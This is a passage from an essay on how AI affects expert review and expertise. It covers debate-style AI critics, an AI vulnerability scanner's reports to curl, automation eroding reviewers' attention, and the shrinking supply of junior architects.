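System design has nothing like Lean. If AI produced a hospital records system that no architect could follow, no program could certify that it would suit the hospital. The hospital could run trials, or it could insist on a design that its architect understands. It would lose little by insisting while AI's best designs resembled people's, but it would lose more as those designs became stranger.

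Harder work should therefore affect pay differently in the two fields. In mathematics, people will pay less for someone to confirm proofs, and perhaps more for someone to explain them or choose the next question. In system design, experts keep their value only while they can spot bad work. Suppose 10% of the payments company's drafts are bad, a failure costs $50,000 and a redesign costs $3,000. A $1,200 review is worth buying only if the architect catches at least 26% of the bad drafts, even if they never reject a good one. If AI's designs became so unfamiliar that the architect caught fewer than that, the company would be right to stop paying for reviews, even though its designs would be no less risky.

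### Help from AI critics

One proposal is to have AI models criticise the work, so that a person can judge something they couldn't have assessed alone. One model points out a specific flaw, another defends the work, and they argue until they have narrowed the dispute to something small enough for the person to check.

A critic might say, for example, that the payments system can charge a customer twice. The defender replies that the card service refuses any payment number it has already charged. The critic answers that the checkout creates a new number each time it retries a payment. A manager who couldn't have assessed the design can now have someone trigger one retry and see whether the number changes. The method relies on false claims being harder to defend than true ones against a capable opponent.

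Akbir Khan and colleagues tested a version of this in 2024. They asked people to choose between two answers to questions about stories they couldn't see. Two AI models that had the full text argued for opposite answers and could quote from it. The human judges chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. That is a large improvement, but the judges could have answered the questions themselves if they had read the stories, whereas an architect can have every document about a design and still not know whether it will be easy to change.

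In a more recent test on real work, a scanning service from Anthropic sent the curl project reports of 45 vulnerabilities in November 2026, and the maintainers assessed them all.

| Maintainers' verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| A real vulnerability | 5 |
| An ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The AI was therefore right that something needed fixing in 41 of 45 cases (91%), but it correctly identified a vulnerability in only 5 (11%). Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, notes that the project had recently raised its standard for vulnerabilities, which lowers the second figure. People who report bugs are also bad at judging how serious they are. In the report that was completely wrong, the AI had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

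These critics save experts most of the effort of finding flaws, but experts still have to decide which flaws matter. So far, the critics have also given them a lot to read.

Critics may save reviewers more time if authors have to deal with them first, because reviewers then never see the mistakes that authors have already fixed. STOC's *Experimental Program* offered authors for the 2026 conference a tool based on Google's Gemini model to check their papers for technical mistakes before submission. The same arrangement at curl would have people check a report with a second AI system before sending it.

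### Experts who only check

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder. The machine handles the ordinary cases, so the operator has to handle the rare, complicated ones and notice when the machine goes wrong, but gets little practice at either because the machine is usually right. In the Cyprus Mail article *AI adoption highlights need for human oversight skills*, Shilpi Handa, an analyst at the market research firm IDC, applies this argument to lawyers and programmers who use AI.

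Aviation is the standard example of automation eroding experts' skills. In 2013 American regulators urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often for this reason. This loss is more general than the "cognitive debt" that architects worry about, which concerns their understanding of a particular system.

Many people already spend much of their time checking AI's output. A commentary in Social Europe cites a spring 2026 poll of more than 2,000 American workers, in which 57% of managers said they had fixed or redone work because a colleague had relied too heavily on AI. That figure would mean more if the poll had also asked how often managers redo work that involved no AI. Among all respondents, 77% said they reviewed AI-assisted work more carefully than work people had done by hand, which suggests that most were still paying attention, or at least thought they were.

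Attention may be harder to maintain as AI improves. According to Social Europe, the Norwegian newspaper VG published an AI-written summary in 2023 saying that the footballer Erling Haaland had been shot. Haaland had only dressed up as a Viking for some photographs, and the AI had misinterpreted a word. At some Norwegian papers, an editor now reads every summary before publication. If one summary in 1,000 contains a mistake and an editor reads 50 a day, the editor will see about one mistake a month, and may be reading less closely by the time it appears.

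It is hard for an employer to see that reviewers have lost attention or skill without testing them. A newspaper could do this by planting a few false summaries and counting how many the editor stops. A company with too many designs to review knows which ones nobody has read, but if its reviewers have stopped noticing mistakes, every design is still signed and the company still pays full price for the reviews.

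### Where new experts come from

Catalini and colleagues think that AI also threatens the supply of new experts. Junior staff usually learn judgement by doing routine work beside senior colleagues, and that work is the easiest to automate. They call this the "Missing Junior Loop", and describe it with an equation for how a stock of expertise S changes over time:

change in S = δEᵞ(M + σP)¹⁻ᵞ − dS

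Here E is time spent studying, M is time spent on routine work, and P is time spent practising on simulated cases. The number σ, between 0 and 1, measures how realistic the simulation is. γ is the importance of theory relative to practice, δ is how fast people learn, and d is the share of expertise they lose in each period. Because study and practice are multiplied together, people who never practise can't become experts, however much they study.

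In the long run, gains equal losses, so S settles at (δ/d)Eᵞ(M + σP)¹⁻ᵞ. Suppose theory and practice matter equally (γ = 0.5), and AI reduces a junior architect's routine work from 30 hours a week to 3. Without simulated practice, the architect's expertise eventually falls by 68%. Making up for the lost 27 hours would take 30 hours of simulation a week if σ were 0.9, but an impractical 54 hours if it were 0.5.

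No company has much reason to prevent this on its own. It would have to spend money training a junior employee whom AI could already replace, and a competitor could then hire the trained expert.

Companies do seem to be employing fewer beginners in some fields. In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied American payroll records from before and after the spread of generative AI. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones and after allowing for changes that affected whole firms. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The study was observational, so other causes, such as the end of the pandemic hiring boom in technology, may explain some of the fall. It also didn't measure skill. If employing fewer juniors now leads to a shortage of senior architects, that shortage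 will take about a decade to appear.

Juniors who do get jobs may learn less from them. In an experiment published in 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly 1,000 secondary-school students in Turkey different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary AI chatbot scored 48% higher than the control group during practice, but 17% lower on a later exam taken without it. Students whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers scored 127% higher than the control group during practice and about the same on the exam.

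Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found something similar among programmers in a 2026 experiment at Anthropic. They had 52 mostly junior engineers learn an unfamiliar programming library, and let a random half use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, a skill reviewers need. The AI group wasn't significantly faster either. Both experiments tested people soon after they had learned something new, so they don't show what years of working with AI do to an architect's judgement.

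The hints-only tutor avoided the harm, which supports a more hopeful view. Routine work is a slow way to learn, because an architect may see only ten large designs through in a career. A simulator could present ten in a week and immediately show how each turned out, giving the architect the prompt feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for reliable intuition. Catalini and colleagues expect such practice to help people master a subject much faster. But a simulator needs records of how real designs turned out, and these are scarce. Where good records exist, an AI developer could also train a model on them.

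Higher pay might also attract people. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), a talk to machine learning researchers, Arvind Narayanan argues that if AI amplifies people's abilities instead of replacing them, now is the best time to develop taste and judgement. He expects organisations to take decades to adapt to AI. But somebody who starts training in 2027 might not be ready to approve a hospital's plan until 2037, and would have to bet that AI still couldn't do it by then.

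Today's experts are making that bet riskier. Whenever an architect corrects an AI draft and explains why, the company that records the correction gains an example to train a model on. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Codifier's Curse". Experts earn their fees on unusual cases, and each solution they record makes similar cases a little more routine. An architect who refused to take part would achieve little, because a competitor with similar experience could accept the fee. Architects' pay might therefore rise for several years as fewer juniors come through, then fall once models have learned enough from the experienced architects.

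If models learned everything the experts know, the lack of juniors wouldn't make designs worse. The danger is greatest if they learn most of it but not all. Suppose AI could handle 95% of system designs so reliably that companies stopped training architects. The few who remained could charge a great deal for the other 5%. After they retired, a hospital with an unusual plan might find nobody able to check it, and would have to give up the plan or go ahead unchecked.
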